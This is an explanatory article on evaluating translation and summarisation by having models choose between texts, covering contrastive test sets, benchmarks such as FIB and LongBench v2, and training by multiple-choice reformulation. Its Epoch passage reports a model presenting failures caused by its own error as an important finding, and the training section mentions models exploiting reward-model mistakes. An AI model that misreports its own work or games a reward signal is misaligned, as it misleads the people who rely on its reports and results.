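Researchers began testing translation systems with contrastive pairs in 2016, when neural networks trained only to translate were replacing older methods. A neural system can give a probability to any translation it is given, which the older systems often couldn't do. *How Grammatical is Character-level Neural Machine Translation?* (Sennrich, 2016) used this ability in LingEval97, a set of about 97,000 pairs of German translations. Each pair contains a human reference translation and a copy of it with one deliberate error.

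### Translations with one deliberate error

A program added the errors automatically, using simple rules. These are examples of each kind:

| Error | English | Correct German | Altered German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article doesn't match noun | of the American Congress | des amerikanischen Kongresses | der amerikanischen Kongresses |
| Verb doesn't match subject | that the plan will be approved | dass der Plan verabschiedet wird | dass der Plan verabschiedet werden |
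| Wrong verb particle | he is resting | er ruht sich aus | er ruht sich an |
| Negation lost | the timing is uncertain | das Timing ist unsicher | das Timing ist sicher |
| Name misspelt | Mr. Ensign's office | Senator Ensigns Büro | Senator Enisgns Büro |

The evaluator compares the two German versions by likelihood scoring, without having the system translate anything. Each version's score is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities divided by the number of tokens. The system passes an item if the reference scores higher, so guessing would get half of the items right.

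Sennrich used the test to compare three systems that differed mainly in whether they handled text as pieces of words or as single characters. They scored almost the same, 26.0 to 26.7, on BLEU, a standard metric that counts the word sequences a translation shares with a reference, but the contrastive test showed differences between them. The two systems that wrote character by character were better at spelling unfamiliar names (98.6% and 98.3%, against 96.1% for the word-piece system) but worse at matching verbs to subjects more than 15 words away (85.2% and 82.3%, against 90.7%). Every system had trouble with lost negations, including the winner of that year's translation competition, which missed 7.3% of them.

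Sennrich also pointed out that the test doesn't measure overall quality, and that it compares only two translations when the system might not write either one. One item has the English sentence "Robert Lewandowski had the best opportunities in the first half." The human translator put the opportunities first and Lewandowski last, which is correct but less usual in German. One of the character-based systems failed the item because it gave a higher score to the version with an incorrect plural verb. Its own translation started with Lewandowski and had the right verb. In another failed item, about a comedy show that "taught us serious lessons", the system's own translation left out "taught". In a third, its translation had the same kind of mistake that the test had caught.

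Müller, Rios and colleagues (2018), in *A Large-Scale Test Set for the Evaluation of Context-Aware Pronoun Translation*, applied the method to a single problem, the choice between *er*, *sie* and *es* as the German for "it". Their test, ContraPro, has 12,000 items from film and television subtitles, 4,000 for each pronoun. In one of them, the English is "It could get tangled in your hair", and the sentence before it mentions a bat. The German for bat, *Fledermaus*, is feminine, so the reference begins with *Sie*:

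- Sie könnte sich in deinem Haar verfangen. (correct)
- Er könnte sich in deinem Haar verfangen.
- Es könnte sich in deinem Haar verfangen.

All three sentences are grammatical German on their own. The researchers took care over this because a system can reject an ungrammatical sentence without using any information about the bat. If a sentence also contained a word such as *seine* ("his" or "its"), they changed that word to match the new pronoun.

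A system that read one sentence at a time got 44% of the items right, compared with 33% for guessing. It did well on *es* (85%), the most common translation of "it", and badly on *sie* (31%) and *er* (17%). The best system that could also read the previous sentence got 60%. Its BLEU score on the same subtitles was only 0.7 points higher than the first system's, so the improvement would have been hard to notice from BLEU alone.

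Müller and colleagues warned that a system which gives the reference the highest score of the three won't necessarily write it. It might give *Sie könnte sich in deinem Haar verfangen* a higher probability than the other two and still write *Es kann sich in deinen Haaren verheddern*, which isn't on the list. The test also gives the system a human translation of the earlier sentences, whereas in normal use it has only its own, which may contain mistakes.

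### False alarms

In *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*, Vamvas and Sennrich (2021) clarified how much these warnings matter in practice by trying the method on errors that translation systems almost never make. In one test, they replaced a random noun in each German reference with *Ding* ("thing"). A sentence about the Prague stock market falling by the close of trading became one about it falling "gegen Ding" ("towards thing"). People use *Ding* this way in casual speech when they forget a word, but translation systems have no reason to. In another test, they used the wrong grammatical case after certain prepositions, a mistake German speakers make when they try too hard to sound correct.

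For comparison, they included two errors that systems do make. They removed the prefix *un-* from words such as *unerwartet* ("unexpectedly"), which reverses the meaning, and they cut a clause from the translation.

They tested a large translation system and a small one trained to imitate the large one's translations, a method called distillation. The table shows how often each system gave the correct version the higher score, first with references written by people and then with references from commercial translation programs.

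| Deliberate error | Large system, human text (%) | Small system, human text (%) | Large system, machine text (%) | Small system, machine text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun replaced by *Ding* | 99.1 | 94.7 | 99.9 | 98.7 |
| Wrong case after preposition | 95.4 | 91.2 | 99.9 | 99.6 |
| *un-* removed | 94.0 | 78.3 | 96.7 | 93.9 |
| Clause left out | 75.5 | 71.3 | 87.7 | 86.3 |

With human references, the small system scored *Ding* higher in about one pair in 19, and the wrong case higher in about one in 11. Both mistakes are very rare in machine translations, whatever the quality of the system, so it would be wrong to read these results in the usual way and conclude that the small system often makes them.

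Vamvas and Sennrich traced the false alarms to the distance between human translations and the text that the systems write. They measured this distance by subtracting the score of the system's preferred option from the score of its own translation. In the *Ding* test, the average difference was 1.2 for the large system and 2.5 for the small one. If the scores use natural logarithms, 2.5 means that the small system gave a typical token of its own translation about 12 times the probability of a typical token of the preferred option. Both options were so unlike anything it would write that its choice between them had little to do with its normal behaviour. The small system was further from human translations because it had trained only on the large system's output.

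These errors can also distort a comparison between two systems. On the test with *un-*, the small system scored almost 16 points below the large one with human-written references, but less than 3 points below it with machine-written ones. A developer who saw only the first result might have rejected the small system for a weakness that came mostly from the test.

Vamvas and Sennrich built a new test set, DistilLingEval, with machine-written references. They had four commercial programs translate the English sentences again, then added the same errors to those translations. On the *Ding* test, this cut the small system's distance from 2.5 to 0.7.

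A machine translation can be wrong, so it needs checking before it can serve as the correct option. The researchers checked mainly by looking for the relevant word in the human reference, and dropped items where the two translations had expressed it differently. This cut the number of items on subjects and verbs from 31,978 to 6,701. They acknowledge that the remaining items may leave out unusual, difficult cases, but accept this because they want the options to resemble what systems write. Some false alarms remain even after this filtering. A score of 86.3% on missing clauses also doesn't measure how many clauses the system will leave out.

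### Choosing a pronoun and writing one

Vamvas and Sennrich had shown that a system can fail a contrastive test on an error it doesn't make. Post and Junczys-Dowmunt (2023), in *Escaping the sentence-level paradigm in machine translation*, found that a system can also pass the test and then make the error. They turned ContraPro into a writing test, in which the system writes its own translation of the English passage and gets a point if that translation contains the right pronoun and neither of the wrong ones.

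They compared three English–German systems that could read several sentences at once. All three had the same design and trained on the same two kinds of material. One was existing translations from the web. The other was back-translation, where German text comes with an English version produced by a machine. The systems differed in which material they saw as connected passages and which as separate sentences:

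| Connected passages from | Choosing (%) | Writing freely (%) | Writing after a human-written start (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 76.5 | 47.8 | 72.2 |
| Web translations only | 71.6 | 41.9 | 67.5 |
| Back-translations only | 77.9 | 70.5 | 71.1 |

The systems in the top and bottom rows differ by 1.4 points when choosing and by almost 23 points when writing. Someone who saw only the choosing scores would think it made no difference which system they used.

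The choosing scores cover all of ContraPro, to allow comparison with earlier work, while the writing scores cover only pronouns that depend on an earlier sentence, which are harder. This difference can't explain the result. In 2,400 of the 12,000 items, the noun is in the same sentence as the pronoun. Even if the top system chose correctly on all of those, it would still need to get at least 70.6% of the other 9,600 right to reach 76.5% overall, compared with the 47.8% it got right when writing.

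For the last column, the researchers gave each system the human German translation up to the word before the pronoun and had it continue from there. The top system's score rose from 47.8% to 72.2%, which closed the gap with the bottom system, whose score barely changed. The top system could supply the right pronoun when it continued the human translation, but it often failed to when it wrote the whole translation itself.

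When the noun was in an earlier sentence, the system wrote the correct pronoun in 94.3% of the cases that called for *es*, but in only 29.9% of those that called for *sie* and 20.7% of those that called for *er*. It seems to have used *es* as a default. The bottom system got 88.8%, 64.7% and 58.8% on the same three pronouns. Post and Junczys-Dowmunt suspect that the web translations caused the bias towards *es*, since some may have come from older programs that translated each sentence separately and so lacked the context needed to choose the right pronoun.

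The French results are similar. The three systems scored almost the same by choice, between 94.3% and 95.1%, but ranged from 60.4% to 77.3% in writing.

The writing test can also score translations wrongly. A system may translate "it" correctly as "the animal" and get no credit, or write *sie* about something else and get credit it doesn't deserve. Post and Junczys-Dowmunt checked some translations by hand and concluded that small differences in the scores mean little but large ones are real. The problem is probably worse when the expected word is less predictable. On English–Russian items where the translator has to supply a verb that the English leaves out, the same systems got about 67% by choice and 27% in writing, but some of the translations marked wrong may have used a different suitable verb.

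### What contrastive tests are still good for

Contrastive tests remain useful for narrow questions about errors that systems are known to make, as in Sennrich's comparison of word pieces and characters. Splitting a sentence into characters makes it a much longer sequence, so there was reason to expect trouble with distant verbs, and the scores did fall as the distance grew. The test also isolates the error under study. A person checking the systems' own translations for mismatched verbs would have had trouble with the comedy show example, where the verb had disappeared.

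Vamvas and Sennrich recommend testing only for errors that can reasonably be expected, with options that resemble what the system would write. They also want evidence from the system's own output before anyone concludes it has a particular ability. Human-written options are still useful for testing whether a system can handle text it wouldn't have written. This matters in tools where a translator types the start of a sentence and the system completes it, or where a client insists on certain terms. For such tools, Post and Junczys-Dowmunt's experiment with a human-written start is closer to real use than free translation.

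Ataee, Huart and Popescu-Belis (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models*, tested 12 general-purpose language models on DiscEvalMT, a small English–French contrastive test set from 2018. In one example, someone says in the first sentence that they haven't been to the river for a while, and in the second that it feels great to finally see it. If the French version of the first sentence uses *rivière* for "river", the second needs the feminine pronoun *la*. If it uses the masculine *fleuve*, the second needs *le*. Each French version of the first sentence appears in a separate item, so a model can't score well by always picking the same pronoun.

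The researchers asked each model to name the better translation, (1) or (2), and asked again with the order reversed, instead of comparing probabilities. GPT-4o did best, with 97% on pronouns and 96% on consistent word choice when the prompt told it to reason step by step. The best results reported for the set in 2018 were 72% and 57%. Llama 3.2, a small open model, got 50% on pronouns with the same prompt because it named the same position almost every time.

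The models then translated the second sentence themselves. GPT-4o had chosen the right pronoun more often than GPT-4 with the reasoning prompt, by 97% to 88%, but their translations scored almost the same. Their BLEU scores were 54 and 53, and GPT-4 was very slightly ahead on COMET, which scores translations using a model trained on human ratings. Both metrics compare the whole sentence with a single reference, so a translation with one wrong pronoun can still score well. Ataee and colleagues' results therefore don't show whether the models that chose the right pronoun also wrote it.

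### Choosing the summary that fits the source

Tests of summarisation by choice have concentrated on factual consistency, which means that the source supports everything in the summary. In 2019, Falke and colleagues published a set of 373 sentences from news articles. According to *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2020), each comes with two summary sentences from the same summarising program, one consistent with the source and one not. The set was meant to test programs that check summaries rather than programs that write them.

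Checking programs soon did well at this. Goyal and Durrett (2020) report a score close to the human one in *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment*. But success with single sentences didn't always carry over to longer texts. *Looking Beyond Sentence-Level Natural Language Inference for Downstream Tasks* (2020) tested a model that chose reasonably well between two sentences but did poorly when given a whole article and five summaries, where it had to rank a sound one first. By 2023, researchers were asking chatbots about Falke's pairs in plain words. *ChatGPT as a Factual Inconsistency Evaluator for Text Summarization* (2023) includes a prompt asking which of two summaries is more consistent with the article sentence.

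The largest of these studies, *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Large Language Models Through News Summarization* (Tam, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2022), was designed to test the language models themselves. It introduced a benchmark called FIB, built from two collections of news articles with human summaries. XSum has BBC articles with very short summaries, and CNN/DM has CNN and Daily Mail articles with summaries of several sentences.

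The human summaries were meant to be the correct options, but many contained information that wasn't in the article. This information was usually true, but it couldn't be verified from the article, which was all the model had. The researchers removed or changed these details, editing as little as possible. About 90% of the correct options from XSum and about 30% of those from CNN/DM needed editing.

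The wrong options were summaries produced by 22 programs and judged by human readers to be inconsistent with the article. The programs for XSum wrote new sentences, while those for CNN/DM copied sentences from the article. Copied sentences can still mislead, as when a summary includes "He resigned on Monday" but leaves out the sentence that said who "he" was, and the reader takes it to be someone else. The benchmark has 3,124 pairs from XSum and 457 from CNN/DM.

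### How FIB scores a summary

Besides favouring short texts, likelihood scoring favours commonplace summaries, which may be probable whatever the article is about. FIB therefore measures how much the article raises the probability of the summary, and divides by the number of tokens T:

score = [log P(summary | article) − log P(summary)] / T

Suppose an accurate summary and an inaccurate one have ten tokens each. The accurate summary has a log-probability of −30 with the article and −50 without it, so its score is (−30 + 50)/10 = 2. The inaccurate summary is a commonplace sentence with a log-probability of −25 with the article and −35 without it, so its score is (−25 + 35)/10 = 1. The inaccurate summary is more probable with the article, but FIB's formula ranks the accurate one first.

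Tam and colleagues tested 23 language models with 1 to 176 billion parameters. BLOOM, the largest, gave the accurate summary the higher score in 72.4% of the XSum pairs, where guessing would get 50%. It failed, for example, on an article about a prize for African leaders that had again gone unclaimed, giving the higher score to a summary that announced a winner.

People had written the correct summaries and programs had written the wrong ones, so BLOOM could have scored 72.4% simply by favouring human style. To check, the researchers paired the human summaries with program-written ones that were also correct. On XSum, the models then chose the human summary about half the time, as they would with no preference for either style. The 72.4% is therefore reasonable evidence that the models were responding to the facts.

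On CNN/DM, BLOOM picked the sound summary in only 9.6% of pairs. The wrong option in these pairs was text copied from the article, and the models almost always gave copied text the higher score, whether or not it was sound. The formula probably contributes to this. In the example above, a copied sentence might have a log-probability of −5 with the article, because the same words appear in the input, and −50 without it. The copied sentence would score 4.5, far above the sound summary. Plain likelihood scoring did better on these pairs, and Tam and colleagues suggest that it favours copied text less. The 9.6% is therefore weak evidence about whether BLOOM would get the facts wrong in a summary of its own.

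The results also depended on where the wrong options came from. When a program made them by hiding names and other details in the reference summary and filling the gaps with its own guesses, every model picked the sound summary in 85% to 100% of pairs. Someone who used only those options would have concluded that the problem was nearly solved. The researchers also tested the summarising programs that had supplied FIB's wrong options for XSum. Most of them picked the sound summary less than half the time when the wrong option came from another of these programs, and they did worst when it was their own.

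T0 and FLAN-T5, two families of models trained on XSum's original summaries, did worse on XSum than models that weren't. Tam and colleagues suggest that these models had learned from the unsupported details in those summaries. A choice test can help with narrow questions like this one about training data.

FIB doesn't measure how often a model writes something unsupported, but researchers can now examine that directly in models' summaries. In their 2026 comparison of human and model summaries, Liu and colleagues added new human summaries that no model could have seen in training. The human lead on faithfulness and informativeness grew on all five datasets.

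### Long documents

Summarisation used to be a standard part of tests of whether a model can handle very long texts. *LongBench* (2023), one of the best known, scored written answers by the words they shared with a reference answer. According to the paper, such scores might not reflect a response's quality, and might be too low for models that write at length.

Bai, Tu and colleagues (2024) made every question in its successor, *LongBench v2*, multiple choice because they considered word-overlap scores unreliable and judge models expensive and possibly biased. The benchmark has 503 questions with four options each, about texts of 8,000 to 2 million words. It is meant to measure deep understanding and reasoning, and no task requires a model to write a summary. The instructions for question writers allowed questions that involve summarising, and one suggested topic was the message that a novel's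 ending conveys. But reviewers accepted only questions with an objective answer, and a final check counted an answer as wrong if it depended on subjective judgement, which left little room for asking which of several points matters most.

LongBench v2 also tests translation by choice, in 20 questions about Kalamang and Zhuang, two rare languages. The model receives a vocabulary book and picks the right translation of a sentence. Bai and colleagues class this as learning from a long text, and don't present it as a measure of translation quality. Human experts with a search tool got 75% right, in a median time of 5.4 minutes. Looking up a few words may have been enough to rule out some options. Twenty questions are also too few to compare models closely, since a model that guessed would get at least eight right about one time in ten.

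Part of the overall score doesn't depend on reading the documents. GPT-4o scored 50.1% with them and 33.1% without them, where guessing would score 25%. On single-document questions, it scored 40.0% without the text. Bai and colleagues suggest that models had seen some of the novels and other documents in training. The options may also have hinted at some answers, as they do in many tests written as multiple choice.

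*One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) describes a test with better protection against both problems. Each of its 1,001 pairs contains a true claim and a false claim about a recently published novel, and the two differ only slightly. The model reads the whole book and judges one claim at a time, so it can't compare the two, and it gets credit only if it judges both correctly. A model that guessed would get a quarter of the pairs right. The paper fairly describes this as a test of whether models can understand and reason about a long story, but a model could pass it without being able to decide what belongs in a summary.

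Researchers still use LongBench v2. *Gated Differentiable Working Memory for Long-Context Language Modeling* (2026), which proposes a way for models to handle long texts, reports results on it and describes the multiple-choice format as a way to make scores reliable. Reliability is a good reason to use the benchmark to compare how well models find and combine information.

A newer benchmark has gone back to written summaries. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *LongBench Pro*, use multiple choice only for questions about documents and past conversations, which make up 240 of their 1,500 items. Another 120 items ask the model to write a summary, either of the whole text or of one topic in it. Each has three reference summaries, and the score is

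0.5 × highest similarity in meaning + 0.5 × highest ROUGE-L

where a program estimates the similarity in meaning and ROUGE-L measures shared wording. For each half of the score, only the closest reference counts. A model can therefore do well with a summary that resembles one reference and not the other two.

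## Does picking the better text show an ability to write it?

Any multiple-choice version of a writing task assumes that a model that can pick the better text could also write one. The pronoun tests cast doubt on this, because two translation systems scored within 1.4 points of each other when choosing but almost 23 points apart when writing. But those systems could only translate, and the tests covered a single point of grammar. People and general-purpose language models might be more consistent between choosing and writing.

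How closely choosing and writing need to match depends on the purpose of the test. To rank models, a test only needs the models that choose better to also tend to write better. If the test is meant to show whether a particular model can translate legal contracts, the model's correct choices must also mean that it could have written translations of similar quality. That can be false even when the ranking is right, just as a converted maths test can rank models correctly and still misjudge many individual answers.

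### Exams for people

Multiple-choice exams date back to the Kansas Silent Reading Test of 1914, which gave schools a quick way to measure reading comprehension. The US Army tried the format on a large scale in 1917, and automatic scoring later made it common in schools and universities. In *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber draw on educators' research since then on what the format measures.

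Multiple choice has its best results in subjects with short, definite answers. When Bridgeman compared the two formats in mathematics, total scores from each predicted university grades about equally well. Balepur and colleagues cite less favourable research on understanding. McKenna (2019) found that students could solve multiple-choice questions without fully understanding the material, which became clear when they answered in their own words. Ozuru and colleagues (2013) found that multiple-choice scores on a passage correlated with what readers already knew about its subject, so the scores overstated how much they had understood from reading it.

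Educators often sort learning goals into the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy: remembering, understanding, applying, analysing, evaluating and creating. Multiple-choice questions mostly test the first three, and good ones for the last three are hard to write. Summarising an article involves the last three, because the writer has to work out how the article fits together, decide what matters and produce a new text. Choosing between two summaries may involve analysis and evaluation, but the reader doesn't have to create anything.

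Some institutions have acted on such concerns. France's *baccalauréat*, the exam at the end of secondary school, uses long essays, and American graduate schools have come to rely less on multiple-choice exams, which can't fully predict how students will do. These decisions show what educators value, but they don't measure how closely the ability to pick the better text is related to the ability to write it. The research on knowledge and comprehension is also only indirect evidence about whether someone who recognises the better translation could have written it.

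### Validation and generation

Balepur and colleagues argue that multiple choice tests validation, the ability to judge existing answers, while writing and coding need generation. They say language models are often inconsistent between the two, so a score for one can't stand in for the other. This is their answer to the objection that a model that picks good answers will probably write good ones too.

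They also argue that multiple choice is far more common in tests than in use. It accounts for 71% of the tasks in OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 79% of those in one public ranking of open models, but they estimate that only 7.2% of requests in a collection of ChatGPT conversations asked the model to evaluate or compare something. This difference wouldn't matter much if a model's skill at choosing text reliably predicted its skill at writing it. The case against using multiple choice to test writing therefore depends mostly on how inconsistent models are between the two.

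One remedy they propose is to have the model explain its choice. In their example, the question is what heat, light and sound are all forms of, and the options are fuel, energy, matter and electricity. The model picks "fuel", but in its explanation it correctly identifies all three as forms of energy. A grader who reads the explanation can see that the model had the right answer and could give it partial credit.

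Explanations would help less with translation. Suppose a model rejects "The storm stopped all flights to the island yesterday" and explains that *Fähren* means "ferries", not "flights". The explanation shows that the model understood the word, but not whether its own translation would be fluent or would mention the island.

In *Can Multiple-choice Questions Really Be Useful in Detecting the Abilities of LLMs?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) tested whether nine models answered consistently when given the same questions as multiple choice and as requests for long written answers. The questions came from four question-answering datasets in Chinese and English. The correlation between the two sets of answers was relatively low.

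Part of the mismatch may come from how models choose. Li and colleagues found that the models favoured options in certain positions, especially the first. A model that knows the answer but leans towards A will sometimes choose the wrong option when it would have written the right answer. The gap between the models' confidence and their accuracy was also larger when they chose an answer than when they wrote one. For example, a model that is 90% confident on each of 100 questions but gets only 70 right has a gap of 20 percentage points.

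### Models that wrote better than they chose

A model can also be better at writing than at choosing, even though choosing looks easier. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, West and colleagues (2023) looked for this pattern in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 using 13 language datasets that covered dialogue, reading comprehension, summarisation, common sense and logical inference.

The two models did each task in two ways: they wrote an answer, which three crowd workers voted acceptable or not, and they picked an answer from a list. Crowd workers also picked answers from the same lists, and judged the human-written answers that came with the datasets. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one model wrote better answers than people did but was worse at picking them, and on seven of those this was true of both models.

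The gap between people and models in choosing the correct text grew when the wrong options were harder to rule out. For the BBC articles in XSum, the easy wrong options were summaries of other articles. To make hard ones, the researchers replaced up to two names or similar details in an article with others from the same article, then had GPT-4 summarise the altered text. GPT-4 picked the correct summary every time when the wrong options were easy, but only 19% of the time when they were hard. People remained accurate on both.

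A score of 19% is lower than guessing would give with five or fewer options, so something must have biased GPT-4 towards the wrong summaries. West and colleagues point to the length and difficulty of the material. But GPT-4 had also written the hard wrong options, while people had written the correct ones, so it may have been biased towards its own style. Flaws in the correct summaries could also have contributed, since Tam and colleagues had found unsupported details in most of XSum's human summaries. These flaws can't be the whole explanation, though, because people could still identify the intended answer.

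Several features of the experiment probably exaggerate the difference between models and people. Many of the human answers were short answer keys, not written as examples of good prose. For a question about why Austin went to a bar after a rough day at work, the human answer was "Settle down", while the model's was a long explanation about relaxing and escaping from stress. Crowd workers who preferred GPT-4's answers often mentioned their length, style and detail.

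The human choosing scores also came from a majority vote of three workers. If each worker is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right more often:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972, or about 97%

The models had no such vote to correct their occasional mistakes.

The two tasks also used different standards. A written answer only had to be acceptable, while a choice had to match the key, and some keys are doubtful. Balepur and colleagues cite a question from a study by Palta and colleagues about how Ash will feel after retaking a failed test and doing better. The options are "relieved", "accomplished" and "proud", and the key is "accomplished", but the readers in the study found "proud" the most plausible. A model that answered "proud" could therefore pass the writing task and fail the multiple-choice one. Doubtful keys alone don't explain the gap either,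 because people in the experiment by West and colleagues faced the same keys and still chose better than the models.

West and colleagues also report that choosing and writing were more closely linked in people than in GPT-4. People tended to choose more accurately on tasks where the human-written answers were more often acceptable, and this relationship was weaker for the model. But the people who chose had not written the answers. The result therefore shows that some tasks are easier for people, whether they are choosing or writing, but it does not show whether a person who is good at choosing is also good at writing.

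When the instructions were strict and easy to check, the pattern reversed, and GPT-4 was often better at checking its own sentences than at writing them. One task asked for a sentence of ten words in which the third is "soft", the seventh is "beach" and the tenth is "math". "We found soft sand along the beach before doing math" satisfies it. Checking that only requires counting, whereas writing the sentence requires planning ahead so that "math" comes tenth. Which skill is stronger depends on the task as well as the model, so no fixed correction could turn a choosing score into a writing score.

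### When a model judges its own work

A model can even contradict itself about a single answer. *The Generative AI Paradox on Evaluation* (2024) describes a case where GPT-4 answered a question correctly, then judged the same answer wrong when asked to evaluate it.

Recent models still produce work that people would reject, and may fail to detect its faults. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks that staff at the research organisation Epoch AI do in their jobs. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that rank highest on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

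An earlier round of the same project shows that a model can judge its own bad work to be good. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. GPT-6 Astra mistakenly allowed them too little text, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. In general, the models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones.

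Models can also be biased towards their own work. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, which found that more advanced models were no less biased in this way, and sometimes more so.

Underwood and colleagues found the opposite in their historical benchmark, where reasoning models usually chose an authentic answer over their own text. But the comparison used some of the models' weakest writing, and the authentic passages came from the period in question, which may have made them easy to recognise.

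If models tend to favour their own work, the result of any multiple-choice test of writing depends on who wrote the wrong options. Suppose two models, X and Y, translate equally well, and each tends to prefer its own style. If X wrote the wrong options, it will choose them more often than Y does and score lower, and the reverse will happen if Y wrote them. Tam and colleagues saw a similar effect with summarising programs, which did worst when the wrong option was their own.

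### Training a model to choose

A training method called VMR-RLVR suggests that practice at choosing the better text can help a model write, which would not happen if the two skills were unrelated. Zhang, Ding and colleagues developed the method at Baidu for tasks such as creative writing, where no program can check whether an answer is right (*Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, 2025).

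The method builds on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which is common in mathematics. A model works through a problem, and a program compares its final answer with the correct one, giving a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Training then makes reasoning that earned a reward more likely. For creative writing, developers usually replace the program with a reward model, a second model trained on human preferences to score text. The model in training can exploit the reward model's mistakes, for example by learning a superficial style that scores well.

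VMR-RLVR uses preference pairs, which consist of a request, a reply that an annotator or another judge preferred and a reply that they rejected. The model reads the two replies in random order, reasons about which is better and answers A or B. A simple program scores the answer 1 if the model picked the preferred reply and 0 if it didn't. The researchers made about 20,000 such questions from three existing collections and removed those that the model already got right more than 85% of the time.

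They first trained a model on these questions alone. Its reasoning about open-ended tasks improved substantially, but its replies became very short and stayed that way. This could have happened because the reward depended only on the letter, so nothing in the training encouraged the model to keep writing full replies.

To prevent this, the researchers added a small amount of ordinary training in which the model wrote replies and a reward model scored them. The combined objective was

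average reward for choosing + 0.1 × average reward-model score for writing

The writing part used a 5% sample of a set of about 20,000 general requests, or roughly 1,000. For comparison, the researchers trained the same starting models with the reward model alone, using all the general requests and the same amount of computing. They then tested every model on seven benchmarks of chat, creative writing and following instructions, in which it had to write its own replies. These are the average scores:

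| Starting model | Before | Reward model only | VMR-RLVR | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 32.66 | 37.47 | 40.76 | +3.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 28.95 | 28.99 | 31.29 | +2.30 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 35.39 | 37.92 | 38.42 | +0.50 |

The paper's text gives the Llama model's gain as 2.6 points, but the scores in its results table differ by 2.30. The third model doesn't reason at length before answering, and Zhang, Ding and colleagues suggest that a model needs strong reasoning to benefit much from the method.

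The averages make the effect on writing look more uniform than it was. For the Qwen reasoning model, almost half of the gain came from one chat benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0, where its score rose from 28.78 to 39.41. For the Llama model, about 80% of the gain came from the two instruction-following benchmarks, while its scores on the two creative-writing benchmarks rose by only 0.97 and 0.60 points. The runs compared in the table differ in their requests as well as in the type of reward. When the reward-model training used the same requests as the multiple-choice questions, the Qwen model's advantage was 1.75 points.

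The researchers also tried direct preference optimisation, a common method that uses the same pairs to make the preferred reply more probable and the rejected one less so. The Qwen model then scored 33.77, only about a point above its starting score. They argue that a model learns more from reasoning about why one reply is better than from copying preferences between texts it didn't write. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that reasoning, because VMR-RLVR also included training on the model's own replies with a reward model.

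### Why a useful training signal can be a poor test

A training signal is useful if following it tends to improve the model. It can be incomplete, because developers can combine it with other signals and test the result separately. Zhang, Ding and colleagues noticed the short replies, added the reward model, and measured success by having the models write.

A test has to be accurate even for models whose skill at choosing text differs from their skill at writing it, and training on choices can produce such models. If the researchers had measured only how often their first model picked the preferred reply, they could have missed that its own replies had become too short.

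The following invented scores show how training on choices can be worthwhile while a test of choosing is misleading:

| Model | Choosing | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| A, before training on choices | 70 | 50 |
| A, after training on choices | 80 | 55 |
| B, no such training | 75 | 60 |

The training improved A's writing by five points, so its developer has good reason to use it. But someone who then compared the two models only on how well they pick the better text would rank A above B, although B still writes better. The same test ranked them correctly before the training. Hong and colleagues make a similar point about benchmarks in general, comparing models trained for a particular test with a student coached for a university entrance exam.

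A test of choosing provides direct evidence about tasks that consist of choosing, such as grading other models' answers or ranking several drafts. Balepur and colleagues recommend keeping multiple choice for these tasks. Ranking drafts can also improve a model's writing. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of producing an acceptable translation on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. If it wrote four drafts and picked one at random, it would still deliver an acceptable translation only 40% of the time. If it always recognised an acceptable draft, it would succeed about 87% of the time (1 − 0.6⁴), failing only when none of the four was acceptable.

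## How are free translations and summaries scored directly?

When a model writes its own translation or summary, someone has to judge a text that isn't in any answer key. Human scores are still the most trusted, and researchers decide how far to trust an automatic method by checking how well its scores agree with human ones.

### Marking errors in translations

One of the most detailed human methods is MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics). An annotator, usually a professional translator, compares the translation with the source, highlights each error, and gives it a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity. A major error changes or obscures the meaning, while a minor one is a small flaw that does not. The usual weights are −1 for a minor error and −5 for a major one (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation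 Systems*).

Suppose a system translates "Der Sturm hat gestern alle Fähren zur Insel gestoppt" as "The storm has stopped yesterday all flights to the island." An annotator would probably mark "flights" as a major mistranslation and "has stopped yesterday" as a minor grammar error, for a total of −6. "The storm stopped the ferries" has no wrong words but leaves out the day and the destination. Depending on how serious the annotator thinks these omissions are, it could score anywhere from −10 (both major) to −2 (both minor).

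Error span annotation (ESA) takes less work than MQM. The annotator highlights each error and marks it as minor or major, but doesn't categorise it. They then rate the whole translation from 0 to 100, where 0 means broken, 33 flawed, 66 good and 100 perfect. At the 2025 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which compares translation systems every year, annotators used ESA for 14 of the 16 language pairs and MQM for the other two.

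### Showing several translations at once

Both methods normally show one translation at a time, and the scores are noisy. An annotator may notice a mistake in one system's translation after missing the same mistake in another's. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) proposes showing several translations of the same document in columns. The annotator marks errors in all of them and rates each translation in steps of five points. The scale has fuller descriptions than the one in ordinary ESA. For example, a score of 45 to 60 means the translation is usable only after substantial revision.

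The researchers tested the method on 97 English passages, each translated into Japanese by nine systems and a human translator. Annotators saw two of the ten translations twice, to check whether they would give the same text the same score.

| Translations on screen | Seconds per passage | Average gap between two annotators | Average gap between one annotator's two scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 9.7 |
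| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 8.4 |

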